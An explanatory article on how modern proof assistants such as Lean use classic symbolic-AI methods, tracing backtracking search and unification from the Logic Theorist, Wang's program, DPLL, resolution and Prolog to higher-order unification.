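# Good Old-Fashioned AI in modern theorem provers: backtracking search and higher-order unification

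## Proof assistants, symbolic AI and the basic vocabulary

A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program in which people or other programs build formal proofs that the assistant checks. A formal proof is written in a symbolic language precise enough for a program to check every step without understanding the subject. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are among the best known proof assistants. Engineers use them to prove that chips and compilers meet their specifications, and mathematicians use them to verify known and new results. Lean's mathematical library alone held more than 270,000 theorems by May 2026, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* by Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026).

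Formal proofs are so long that nobody writes out every step. Proof assistants fill in much of the detail with methods developed in symbolic AI and logic between the 1950s and the 1990s. The two central methods are backtracking search, which tries choices in order and undoes those that fail, and higher-order unification, which solves equations whose unknowns may be functions.

An automatic prover takes a statement and searches for a complete proof without human guidance. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, gives two reasons why automatic search cannot replace interactive work. First, a program can in principle settle any question that involves only "and", "or" and "not", but no procedure can decide every statement about whole-number arithmetic, and even simple specifications need arithmetic. Second, the specifications of real systems may run to hundreds of pages, and automatic search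 scales badly.

### A three-line proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in the Lean community's *MetaM*, a guide for people who write their own proof procedures:

```
theorem twice (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat)
    (h : ∀ x, f x = x) : f (f n) = n := by
  apply Eq.trans
  apply h
  apply h
```

The first two lines state the theorem. f is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, n is a natural number, and h is the assumption that f x = x for every x. (In Lean, f x means f(x).) The claim, which comes after the last colon, is that applying f twice to n gives n.

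A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for it. The proof starts with one goal, f (f n) = n, with f, n and h available. A tactic is a procedure that replaces a goal with simpler goals or closes it. If it can do neither, it fails. All three lines of the proof use the tactic `apply`, which matches the conclusion of a known fact against the goal and leaves the fact's premises as new goals. This matching is a case of unification, which finds values for the unknowns that make two expressions equal.

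`Eq.trans` is the rule that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Its conclusion fits the goal if a is f (f n) and c is n, but nothing in the goal determines b. Lean puts in a placeholder and carries on with two goals:

```
f (f n) = ?b
?b = n
```

The symbol ?b is a metavariable, a placeholder for a value to be found later. The second line of the proof applies h to the first goal. For f x = x to match f (f n) = ?b, x must be f n, so ?b must also be f n. Lean records this value. Since ?b stands for the same expression wherever it occurs, the remaining goal becomes f n = n. The third line closes it by applying h again, with n for x.

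Lean represents the goals themselves as metavariables too. Its logic treats a proof as an expression and the statement proved as the type of that expression, so an open goal is simply a hole where an expression of the right type has to go. If ?p is the original goal and ?q and ?r are the two goals that `Eq.trans` left, the three tactics filled the holes like this:

```
?p := Eq.trans ?q ?r
?q := h (f n)
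?r := h n
```

Substituting the values gives the finished proof term, `Eq.trans (h (f n)) (h n)`. This short form omits some arguments, such as the middle value `f n`. Lean fills them in during elaboration, the step that turns what a user wrote into a complete formal term.

A hole can stand for something other than a proof. In *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026), the hole stands for the derivative of a given function, and the system has to find both the derivative and a proof that it is correct.

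### Finding a proof and checking one

Only the kernel, a small part of a proof assistant, can accept something as a theorem. In Lean, it receives the finished term and checks that the types fit, regardless of how the term was found. Rocq works similarly. According to its *Writing proofs*, an incomplete proof is a partial term with holes for the open goals, and the user passes the completed term to the kernel. Isabelle follows an older design, in which only the kernel's functions can create an object of the type "theorem". Paulson explains that this removes the need to store the proof.

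Finding a proof and checking it can differ greatly in difficulty, as a small example from de Moura shows. If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some k, and proving that n² is odd requires a number m with n² = 2m + 1. A person or program must find m = 2k² + 2k. The check is then routine algebra, since both sides equal 4k² + 4k + 1. De Moura's proof names this m and leaves the algebra to a tactic. He also shows an incorrect proof that 3 is odd, which Lean rejects because it uses k = 2, and 2 · 2 + 1 is 5.

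This division of labour allows a tactic to guess, take shortcuts or contain programming errors. According to *Tactic Proofs* in The Lean Language Reference, a faulty tactic can at worst produce "a confusing error message". The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement captures what its author had in mind. Someone who defines "odd" wrongly can get a valid proof of a theorem they did not intend.

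### Lambda terms and bound variables

In the Lean term `h (f n)`, `h` is a function applied to the argument `f n`. Given a number `x`, `h` returns a proof that `f x = x`. Expressions built this way are lambda terms, and their notation comes from the lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s.

The term λx. x + 3 is the function that adds 3. (Lean writes it `fun x => x + 3`.) To apply it to 4, one removes the λx and puts 4 in place of x:

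(λx. x + 3) 4 → 4 + 3 → 7

The first of these steps is called beta-reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) defines a term of the pure calculus as a variable, one term applied to another, or λx followed by a term. Proof assistants add constants such as 3 and +, and they give every term a type. The type of λx. x + 3 is Nat → Nat, which means that it takes a natural number and returns a natural number. A function of two arguments takes them one at a time. For example, applying λx. λy. x + y to 3 gives λy. 3 + y, a function that takes the second number.

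The x in λx. x + 3 is a bound variable. It marks a place and has no meaning outside the term, so λy. y + 3 is the same function. A variable that no λ binds is free, like the y in λx. x + y. Programs must keep free and bound variables distinct when they substitute. For example, when λx. λy. x + y is applied to a free variable also named y, careless substitution gives λy. y + y, which doubles its argument, because the λy captures the free y. The correct procedure first renames the bound variable and gives λz. y + z, the function that adds y.

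Computation also determines which terms count as equal. The *Dependent Type Theory* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4 calls terms that reduce to the same value "definitionally equal". Lean's type checker treats them as the same, so nobody has to prove that (λx. x + 3) 4 is 7. This relation is narrower than equality in ordinary mathematics. The functions λx. x + 1 and λx. (x + 2) − 1 always return the same value, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the rules of the lambda calculus alone do not show that they are the same function.

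Metavariables can stand for functions as well as numbers, which makes unification much harder. The equation ?F 4 = 7 has λx. x + 3 as a solution, but also λx. 7, which ignores its argument.

### Search trees

The three-line proof has no wrong steps because a person chose them, but a program that chooses its own steps will make mistakes. The Lean tutorial chapter *Tactics* proves x = w from the assumptions x = y, y = z and z = w. Suppose there is a fourth assumption, x = v, which is true but useless, and the program may read equations only from left to right.

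The possible paths of the search form a tree. Each node is a proof state (the list of goals still open), and the root is the original goal x = w. Each branch is a choice. Using x = v leaves the goal v = w, which is a dead end because no assumption starts with v. The program then backtracks, meaning it returns to the earlier choice, discards everything that followed from it, including any values it gave to metavariables, and tries the next alternative. Using x = y leaves y = w, and then using y = z leaves z = w, which is an assumption.

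With four assumptions the tree is tiny, but it grows quickly with depth. If there are 10 choices at each of 8 steps, the tree has 10⁸, or 100 million, paths, and every further step multiplies that number by ten. Faster computers can therefore search only slightly deeper. Reducing the number of choices, trying them in a better order, or detecting dead ends early helps much more.

Metavariables help with the first of these. Without ?b, a program applying `Eq.trans` would immediately have to choose the middle expression from infinitely many candidates. The placeholder lets the program postpone that choice until h determines the expression.

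### Good Old-Fashioned AI and learning from data

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the phrase "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He used it for the theory that people deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably, and that thinking reasonably amounts to automatically manipulating symbols inside the head.

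Haugeland returned to the idea of Good Old-Fashioned AI in an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). In his account, the breakthrough came in the early 1950s, when people realised that computers could go beyond arithmetic and manipulate any symbols, provided that someone precisely specified the structures, the operations and the conditions for each operation. Formal logic already consisted of manipulating symbols under explicit rules, and people had associated it with reasoning since Aristotle. He called the approach "old-fashioned" because in 1985 many younger researchers were turning to connectionism, the study of neural networks.

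By 2006 Haugeland thought the programme had failed, partly because of the kind of growth seen in search trees. His example, taken from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is the sentence "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that the pen must be a playpen, because boxes do not fit inside fountain pens. A program could store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens and still have no way to identify size as the relevant fact. If it tries combinations of stored facts, the number of combinations grows out of control. Theorem proving avoids part of this problem because the assumptions are all stated in symbols, but picking the useful lemma out of a library of 270,000 is still a problem of relevance.

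The phrase is now commonly used more broadly than Haugeland used it, to mean AI that applies explicit rules to symbols rather than learning numerical weights from data. The tactic `apply` is GOFAI in this broader sense but would hardly qualify in Haugeland's, which concerned general intelligence. People have long disagreed about whether theorem proving is AI at all.

MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, illustrates the contrast with machine learning. It diagnosed bacterial infections using about 600 rules that its builders collected by interviewing doctors, and it could justify an answer by citing the rules it had used. Machine learning avoids that laborious collecting and can draw on far more material, but it loses this kind of accountability, as Paulson (2023) observes in *Memories*. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually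 changes the weights until the outputs fit the examples, without anyone writing down a rule.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A proof produced this way is a sequence of likely tokens, so it still needs a checker.

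### Deterministic, sound, complete and predictable

A program is deterministic if it always gives the same result for the same input, program version and settings. The three `apply` lines are deterministic, so they produce the same proof term on every run. Determinism does not guarantee correctness, since a program that labelled every statement a theorem would also be deterministic.

That program would be unsound. A sound prover proves only what follows from the axioms and assumptions. It does not have to be deterministic. A search that picks its lemmas at random is still sound if a sound kernel checks whatever it finds.

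In practice, soundness also depends on the kernel's code being free of bugs that let it accept false proofs, and Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it allowed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel to make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which every statement follows. The second, found by Ramana Kumar, was more serious. The kernel's treatment of certain nested type definitions bypassed the type checker, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says the exploit worked even under Comparator, Lean's tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. Kumar used the bug to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker,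 also accepted the false proof because of a separate bug that Kumar had found in it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts the episode and adds that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs.

One response is to verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a type checker for Lean, written in Lean, with proofs that parts of it are correct. The work has exposed one soundness bug.

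A prover is complete if it finds a proof whenever one exists. Logicians also call a logic itself complete. Zach (2024) explains in *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* that a logic is sound and complete when the statements provable in it are exactly those that logically follow. First-order logic, which allows "for all" and "there exists" over objects but not over functions or sets, is complete, so a program with unlimited time and memory can find a proof of anything that follows. But Paulson stresses that there is no general way to know how much effort a proof will take, or whether the search is hopeless because the statement is false. Provers in daily use stop at some limit, so they are not complete.

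A poor order of choices can also make the search incomplete. If the search for x = w has the additional assumption y = x, and the program tries it before y = z, the program will alternate between the goals x = w and y = w forever on every run, even though a three-step proof exists.

A tactic is predictable if the user can foresee its result. A person can work through `apply h` on paper, but nobody can do that for a search over thousands of lemmas, even a deterministic one. Adding a single lemma to the library may make the search take a different path and break an old proof. The search is still deterministic, because its input has changed, but the user could not have foreseen the failure.

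## 1956–1972: From the Logic Theorist to resolution and Prolog

A procedure can be sound, complete and deterministic but still of little use. In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with M. Presburger's 1929 algorithm, which decides every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication. Davis (2001) writes in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* that the program's greatest success was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even. Logicians now know that the algorithm's running time grows faster than exponentially.

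Davis describes two routes to something better. One was to find out how people construct proofs and write programs that do the same. The other was to start from the work of logicians, who had already reduced reasoning to standard forms that an algorithm could process. Neither looked easy, because mathematicians had left only vague anecdotes about how they find proofs, and Church and Turing had shown that no algorithm can settle every question of first-order logic.

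### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon tried to imitate how people find proofs. Their program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program handled only propositional logic, which combines simple statements using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→). Whitehead and Russell start from five axioms and derive theorems by substituting formulas for variables, replacing defined symbols (P → Q is short for ¬P ∨ Q), and applying detachment, the rule that A and A → B together give B.

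The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove. It first tried substitution, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that turns into the goal when formulas replace its variables. If that failed, it tried detachment. For a goal B, it looked for a known theorem A → B and made A the new goal. For a goal A → C, it could also try chaining, which meant finding a known theorem A → B and making B → C the new goal, or finding a known theorem B → C and making A → B the new goal.

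Suppose the goal is P ∨ ¬P, and the program already has the axioms and the theorem P → (P ∨ P). A proof by these methods runs as follows:

```
P ∨ ¬P          the goal
¬P ∨ P          detachment, using (P ∨ Q) → (Q ∨ P)
P → P           the same formula, by the definition of →
(P ∨ P) → P     chaining, using P → (P ∨ P)
                closed: this is an axiom
```

Detachment corresponds to `apply` in Lean, and chaining does for implications what `Eq.trans` did for equations in the three-line proof. But the program had to choose its own steps. The axiom Q → (P ∨ Q) also fits the original goal, but using it leaves ¬P to prove, which is not a theorem. Nothing in the goal shows this in advance. The program therefore kept a list of open subproblems and switched to another when it made no progress on one.

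Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of *Principia*, and it proved 38. In most of the 14 failures it ran out of time or memory, though its builders knew of one theorem that it could not prove at all and suspected the same of another. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, ¬(P ∨ Q) → ¬P, and gave up after 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which regroups P ∨ (Q ∨ R) as (P ∨ Q) ∨ R.

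### Wang's program

In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program of about 1,000 lines for an IBM 704. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) reports that it proved all of the roughly 220 propositional theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in 37 minutes, most of it spent reading cards and printing. The computing took less than three minutes. The 52 theorems from the Logic Theorist's test needed less than half a minute of computing. Theorem 2.45 needed less than a quarter of a second, nearly 3,000 times faster than the Logic Theorist. The two programs ran on different machines, but hardware alone does not explain that difference.

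Wang built on proof systems that Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had devised around 1930. His program works on sequents. A sequent has a list of formulas on the left and another on the right, and it holds if, whenever everything on the left is true, at least one formula on the right is true. Wang separated the lists with an arrow, but ⊢ is now more usual. Each rule removes one connective:

- ¬A on either side becomes A on the other side.
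- A ∨ B on the right becomes the two formulas A, B.
- A ∨ B on the left produces two sequents, one with A and one with B, and both must hold.

The rules for the other connectives are similar. When no connectives remain, the sequent is valid if the same letter stands on both sides. This is the whole proof of number 2.45:

```
¬(P ∨ Q) ⊢ ¬P
         ⊢ ¬P, P ∨ Q
       P ⊢ P ∨ Q
       P ⊢ P, Q          valid: P is on both sides
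```

If the formula is not a theorem, the same procedure gives a counterexample. For example, P ∨ Q ⊢ P splits into P ⊢ P, which is valid, and Q ⊢ P, which fails when Q is true and P is false.

Wang's method needs no guessing because the sequents a rule produces are, taken together, equivalent to the one it started from, so no step can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. With detachment, the Logic Theorist could replace a true goal B with a false A, so failing to prove A did not show that B was unprovable. Wang's program takes the leftmost connective each time, and it must finish because every step leaves fewer connectives.

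Wang's procedure can still take a long time because some rules produce two sequents, so a formula with k connectives may need up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 lines. Wang tried a formula with 13 occurrences of "if and only if", whose complete proof has about 16,000 lines. The machine reached the answer in under 30 minutes when it did not print the proof. It never had to store more than 13 waiting lines. The program had to prove every waiting line eventually, rather than choose among them, and it never undid a step.

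"For all" and "there exists" break this arrangement because a proof may need the same assumption several times with different values, and nobody can say in advance how many times. Wang was surprised to find that the theorems of this kind in *Principia* avoid the problem because, after some rearrangement, they all fall into a class that an algorithm can decide, in which no "there exists" has a "for all" inside its scope. A program he finished in 1959 proved more than 350 theorems in 8.4 minutes. Davis quotes Wang's conclusion that even in a rich field, the theorems people actually prove mostly use a small part of its resources.

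In a less successful experiment, Wang had the machine form propositions by itself and keep the interesting theorems. It tested about 14,000 propositions an hour and stored about 1,000 theorems, but his rules for recognising trivial ones were so crude that he did not try to analyse the output.

### The quarrel over simulation and algorithms

Wang harshly criticized the Logic Theorist in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, writing that "there is no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife" and that Newell, Shaw and Simon had failed to kill the chicken even with one.

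Wang objected partly to Newell, Shaw and Simon's claim that an automatic procedure would need thousands of years to prove number 2.45. They had in mind what they called the British Museum algorithm, which generates all possible proofs until the right one turns up. Wang replied that comparing heuristics with a particularly inefficient algorithm could hardly show that heuristics were superior. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also dismissed truth tables, which check a formula under every combination of true and false, because these do not yield a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang did not see why the derivations his machine printed were any less acceptable. Davis adds that Emil Post had in effect shown in 1921 how to turn a truth table into a *Principia* proof, and that Newell, Shaw and Simon seem not to have known this.

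In *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957), Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the program as a case study in problem solving, and they hoped to apply the resulting theory to human learning. They were not trying to build the fastest prover. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that AI researchers answered Wang by stressing the search for how humans would solve such problems. On that view, an algorithm made for propositional logic is irrelevant, because people also solve problems for which they have no algorithm. Davis thinks that Wang never quite understood this, but also that Newell, Shaw and Simon invited his attack by writing as if the British Museum algorithm were the only alternative.

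Heuristics were easier to justify in plane geometry than in propositional logic, because the decision procedure for geometry was far too slow to use. Herbert Gelernter's Geometry Machine, written in the same spirit as the Logic Theorist, worked backwards through subproblems and consulted a diagram stored as coordinates. If two angles looked equal in the diagram, they might be worth proving equal.

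The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. Wang had no objection to partial methods where no efficient algorithm exists, citing number theory and first-order logic as examples. He only wanted to save them for such problems and to call them "strategies", because he found the emotional appeal of the word "heuristic" misleading. Newell says that the argument had faded by the mid-1960s. Part of the trouble was that whether a program is heuristic depends on the problem it is meant for and what its user knows, as well as on its text.

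Wang's program was plainly better than the Logic Theorist at proving the theorems in *Principia*. Paulson finds it odd that people celebrate the Logic Theorist and overlook Wang, and suggests this is because they saw one as a simulation of thought and the other as merely an algorithm. In a 1984 essay reprinted in *Computation, Logic, Philosophy*, Wang was annoyed that critics of AI used his propositional program to attack Newell, Shaw and Simon and ignored his more interesting result about "for all" and "there exists". He wrote the essay on the occasion of a prize for automatic theorem proving sponsored by the main international AI conference.

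Simon predicted in 1956 that a computer would prove a new mathematical theorem within ten years. According to Beeson's *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, this took until 1996, when the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem about the axioms of Boolean algebra that the logician Alfred Tarski had failed to solve. EQP relied on search and made no attempt to imitate people. It found a fifteen-line proof after eight days.

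Still, the Logic Theorist had a longer influence on how provers are organised. Davis acknowledges that many later programs followed its pattern of working backwards, generating subproblems and looking for substitutions that make a theorem match. Interactive proving, which Mackenzie (1995), in *The automation of proof*, treats as separate from the two rival kinds of automatic proving, also has something in common with Wang's work. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, quote his original aim of taking textbooks as outlines and having the machine fill in the gaps, which is roughly what people now use tactics for.

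### Backtracking gets a name

People solved puzzles and mazes by retracing their steps long before computers existed. The mathematician D. H. Lehmer coined the word "backtrack" for this method in the 1950s, and *Backtrack Programming* (1965), by Solomon Golomb and Leonard Baumert, gave a general account of it. A solution is a list of choices x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ, each from a finite set. The program makes one choice at a time and tests the incomplete list. If the list breaks a condition, the program tries the next value for the latest choice, and if no value is left, it returns to the previous choice.

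The standard illustration is placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On a 4 × 4 board each column needs one queen, so the choices are the rows for columns 1 to 4:

```
1, 3          no safe row in column 3: go back
1, 4, 2       no safe row in column 4: go back
2, 4, 1, 3    solution
```

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to put one queen in each column. The first line rules out 16 of them, because no choice for columns 3 and 4 can complete an arrangement that starts with 1, 3. Backtracking saves work only through tests like this, which apply to incomplete arrangements. If a program could test only complete ones, backtracking would try every arrangement in order.

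### The Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland procedure

Davis and the philosopher Hilary Putnam brought this kind of search to logic, though their first method did not backtrack. In the summer of 1958, with support from the US National Security Agency, they studied how to test whether a large propositional formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Such a test can also prove a statement by showing that its negation is unsatisfiable.

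Their procedure requires the formula to be written as a set of clauses. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a letter or its negation. All the clauses must be true together. Two of the rules simplify the set without guessing. If a clause consists of a single literal, that literal must be true. If a letter is always negated or never negated, the procedure can safely give it the value that makes those literals true.

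When neither rule applied, Davis and Putnam eliminated a letter P by combining every clause that contains P with every clause that contains ¬P. From P ∨ A and ¬P ∨ B, for example, they obtained A ∨ B. If ten clauses contain P and ten contain ¬P, this can produce a hundred new ones. George Logemann and Donald Loveland tried to program this rule and found that it used too much memory. They replaced it with splitting, in which the program assumes that P is true and simplifies the formula, then assumes that P is false if the first case leads to a contradiction. The program kept the formula for the second case on a tape drive while it worked on the first.

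Take these four clauses:

```
P ∨ Q
P ∨ ¬Q
¬P ∨ R
¬P ∨ ¬R
```

If P is true, the first two clauses hold and the others shrink to R and ¬R, which contradict each other. The program then backtracks and makes P false, so the last two clauses hold and the others shrink to Q and ¬Q, which also contradict each other. Both cases fail, so the clauses are unsatisfiable, and the program has checked two cases instead of all eight assignments to P, Q and R. Without the clause P ∨ ¬Q, making P false and Q true would satisfy the rest, and the statement whose negation these clauses express would not be a theorem.

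Modern SAT solvers, which test propositional formulas with far more letters, descend from this procedure. Its inventors wanted it for first-order logic, but it did not remove the main obstacle there. By Herbrand's theorem, a set of first-order clauses is contradictory exactly when some finite set of their instances is. An instance is made by replacing a clause's variables with terms such as a or f(a, a). Early programs generated instances blindly and tested them in batches. With one constant a and one two-place function f, there are 677 terms in which f is nested at most four deep, so a clause with three variables has about 310 million instances. Davis, Logemann and Loveland could test a batch very efficiently, but they concluded in 1962 that they would get no very interesting results until someone found a way to avoid generating useless terms.

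### First-order unification

In 1960 the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz published the key idea that a program can leave the variables as unknowns and look for values that would produce a contradiction. Two literals contradict each other if one is the negation of the other, so finding these values means solving equations between terms, which is called unification. Lean's placeholder ?b in the three-line proof postpones a choice in the same way. Davis recounts how several people then came closer to a practical method. A program at Bell Laboratories already contained a unification algorithm in 1964, and Herbrand had used such equations in his 1930 thesis, as Gérard Huet later pointed out. But J. A. Robinson's 1965 paper made unification a standard tool.

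Robinson's algorithm compares two terms from left to right and stops at the first place where they differ. If one of the two subterms there is an unknown, and the other does not contain it, the algorithm substitutes the other subterm for the unknown everywhere and compares again. Otherwise the terms have no unifier.

Take the equation f(x, g(y)) = f(g(a), x), where x and y are unknowns and a is a constant. (Lean would write the unknowns as ?x and ?y.)

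```
f(x, g(y))        f(g(a), x)         x differs from g(a):  x := g(a)
f(g(a), g(y))     f(g(a), g(a))      y differs from a:     y := a
f(g(a), g(a))     f(g(a), g(a))      equal
```

The first substitution also replaced x with g(a) in the second argument on the right, and this determined y. Each substitution permanently removes an unknown, so the algorithm always stops.

Unification can fail in two ways. The equation f(x) = g(x) has no solution because the function symbols differ whatever the value of x. The equation x = f(x) has no solution because no finite term contains itself as a proper part. Replacing x with f(x) gives f(x) = f(f(x)), which has the same difference one level further in. The test for this second kind of failure, now known as the occurs check, keeps the algorithm sound. For example, write s(x) for the number after x, and suppose that less(x, s(x)) holds for every x.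 To conclude that less(y, y) holds for some y, a program would have to match it with less(x, s(x)), which makes x equal to y and then requires y = s(y). Without the occurs check, the program would accept this match and wrongly conclude that some number is less than itself.

Many equations have more than one solution. The equation f(x) = f(g(y)) holds if x is g(a) and y is a, and also if x is g(g(a)) and y is g(a). The algorithm returns only x := g(y) and leaves y unspecified. This is a most general unifier because every other unifier can be obtained from it by filling in more values. Robinson proved that whenever two terms have a unifier, his algorithm finds a most general one. It is unique apart from the names of the remaining variables.

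This simplifies search. A program still has to choose which facts to combine, but once it has chosen, it can use the most general unifier and never has to try another. It loses this advantage when unknowns can stand for functions. For example, neither of the two solutions given earlier for ?F 4 = 7 is a special case of the other.

### Resolution

Robinson put unification inside a single rule of inference, resolution. Resolution takes two clauses, unifies a literal in one with a literal of opposite sign in the other, removes both and joins what is left. This is Davis and Putnam's step from P ∨ A and ¬P ∨ B to A ∨ B, except that the two occurrences of P need only be unifiable, not identical. To prove a statement, one adds its negation to the assumptions and derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

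Suppose that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cat, and we want to prove that Ann has a grandchild. The third clause below says that a parent of a parent is a grandparent, and the fourth denies that Ann has a grandchild w:

```
1. parent(ann, bob)
2. parent(bob, cat)
3. ¬parent(x, y) ∨ ¬parent(y, z) ∨ grandparent(x, z)
4. ¬grandparent(ann, w)

5. ¬parent(ann, y) ∨ ¬parent(y, w)     from 3 and 4:  x := ann, z := w
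6. ¬parent(bob, w)                     from 1 and 5:  y := bob
7. empty clause                        from 2 and 6:  w := cat
```

The proof also yields an answer, since the last unification shows that the grandchild is Cat.

Robinson showed that resolution is complete, meaning that it can derive the empty clause from any contradictory set of first-order clauses. The full rule also merges literals within a clause when they unify. A program using resolution needed no separate test for propositional logic, and the user no longer had to tell it which terms to try. Two years earlier, Robinson had required the user to supply those terms and had guessed that finding them was the truly creative part of building a proof.

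According to Newell, resolution became central to AI in the late 1960s. Researchers used it to answer questions, plan a robot's actions and write programs, and for a while it seemed that every general AI system would be built around a theorem prover.

The trouble was that resolution produces true consequences whether or not they help. Two clauses are enough to show it:

```
even(0)
¬even(x) ∨ even(s(s(x)))
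```

Suppose one clause means that 0 is even, and a second means that adding two to an even number gives an even number. Resolving them gives even(s(s(0))), or "2 is even". Resolving that with the second clause gives "4 is even", and so on without end. The second clause also resolves with a renamed copy of itself, giving a rule for adding four, then one for adding six. Every new clause can combine with the old ones. Davis says that resolution by itself could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

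Researchers responded by restricting which clauses the program could combine. The set-of-support strategy allows a step only if at least one of the two clauses is the negated goal or descends from it. In this example it forbids combining the two assumptions, so the program no longer counts through the even numbers without reference to the goal. Another strategy uses clauses with a single literal first, because resolving with them makes the other clause shorter. These rules helped, but the number of clauses still grew quickly on harder problems. Newell identifies two weaknesses in the design. The program treated all statements alike, regardless of what they meant, and there seemed to be no way to give it advice on how to solve a problem.

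Wang was harsher. He grouped resolution with work that is of little interest to mathematicians or engineers, but that its defenders present to mathematicians as practical and to engineers as theoretical. His judgement now looks wrong, since by 2001 Davis counted resolution-based provers among the most successful in the field.

### Prolog

Prolog, whose name comes from the French for "programming in logic", made a virtue of the missing advice by letting the programmer control the search. Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed it in Marseille in 1972, drawing on work by Robert Kowalski in Edinburgh. It restricts clauses to those with at most one literal that is not negated. Such a clause reads naturally as a rule, with one conclusion and any number of conditions. Prolog writes the conclusion first, and `:-` means "if":

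```
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cat).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z).
```

Capital letters mark variables. To check whether `ancestor(ann, cat)` holds, Prolog looks for the first clause whose conclusion unifies with this goal and replaces the goal with the clause's conditions. It tries clauses from top to bottom and conditions from left to right. When no clause matches a goal, it backtracks to the most recent choice.

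Here the first `ancestor` rule leaves the goal `parent(ann, cat)`, which no fact matches. Prolog backtracks to the second rule, which leaves the goals `parent(ann, Y)` and `ancestor(Y, cat)`. Solving the first sets Y to `bob`. The first rule then reduces the remaining goal, `ancestor(bob, cat)`, to `parent(bob, cat)`, which is a fact. If the user asks for more answers, Prolog treats the success as a failure and continues from the most recent choice.

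Proof assistants use much the same loop when they search backwards with a set of known lemmas, but they cannot take every shortcut that Prolog does. Most Prolog systems leave out the occurs check by default because it takes time and rarely matters in ordinary programs. Given the fact `less(X, s(X))`, such a system will therefore report that `less(Y, Y)` has a solution. A proof assistant's kernel would reject this result.

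Prolog explores each branch to the end before it looks at the next. This depth-first order needs little memory, since the program stores only the current branch and the choices still open along it. The price is that a branch may have no end. Suppose the programmer writes the two `ancestor` rules like this instead:

```
ancestor(X, Z) :- ancestor(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
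```

Logically, the new rules make the same people ancestors. But to prove `ancestor(ann, cat)`, Prolog now tries to prove `ancestor(ann, Y)`, which leads it to try `ancestor(ann, Y1)`, and so on until it runs out of memory. It never reaches the second rule, although a short proof exists. As in the endless search for x = w, the search fails only because of the order of the choices.

A breadth-first search, which explores all branches one step at a time, would find the proof, but it would have to store every unfinished branch, and their number multiplies with each step. A later compromise, iterative deepening, runs a depth-first search with a limit of one step, then starts again with a limit of two, then three. It keeps depth-first search's low memory use but cannot get stuck on an endless branch. With 10 choices at each step, the searches with limits of one to seven steps together add only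 about 11 per cent to the number of paths in the search with a limit of eight.

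## 1972–1993: Higher-order unification, from Huet's procedure to Miller's patterns

First-order unification finds unknown objects, such as Ann's grandchild in the resolution proof. But induction and replacing equals by equals, two of the most common steps in mathematics, require a program to find an unknown function.

By the induction rule, P m holds for every natural number m if P 0 holds and P n implies P (n + 1) for every n. P is a function that takes a number and returns a statement. To apply the rule to the goal ∀m. 0 + m = m, a program must unify it with ∀m. P m, which gives P := λm. 0 + m = m. Beta-reduction then turns P 0 into 0 + 0 = 0, the first of the two new goals.

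The rule for replacing equals is that if a = b and P a hold, then P b holds. Suppose we know that k = 3 and want to prove even (3 + 3). Matching a = b with k = 3 leaves the equation P 3 = even (3 + 3) to solve for P. The value of P determines which occurrences of 3 the program replaces. With P := λx. even (x + x), the new goal P k is even (k + k). With P := λx. even (x + 3), it is even (k + 3). First-order unification finds neither value of P, because it treats P as a name for `even`, compares 3 with 3 + 3, and fails.

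Programs that cannot solve such equations need the user to supply the solution. *Natural Deduction as Higher-Order Resolution* (Paulson, 1985) gives two examples from LCF, an early proof assistant. From 0 = 0 one can conclude ∃x. x = x, ∃x. 0 = x, ∃x. x = 0 or ∃x. 0 = 0, so LCF's rule for "there exists" took the intended conclusion as an extra argument. Induction had to be written as program code that took the formula P as an argument, because variables in LCF's logic could not stand for formulas.

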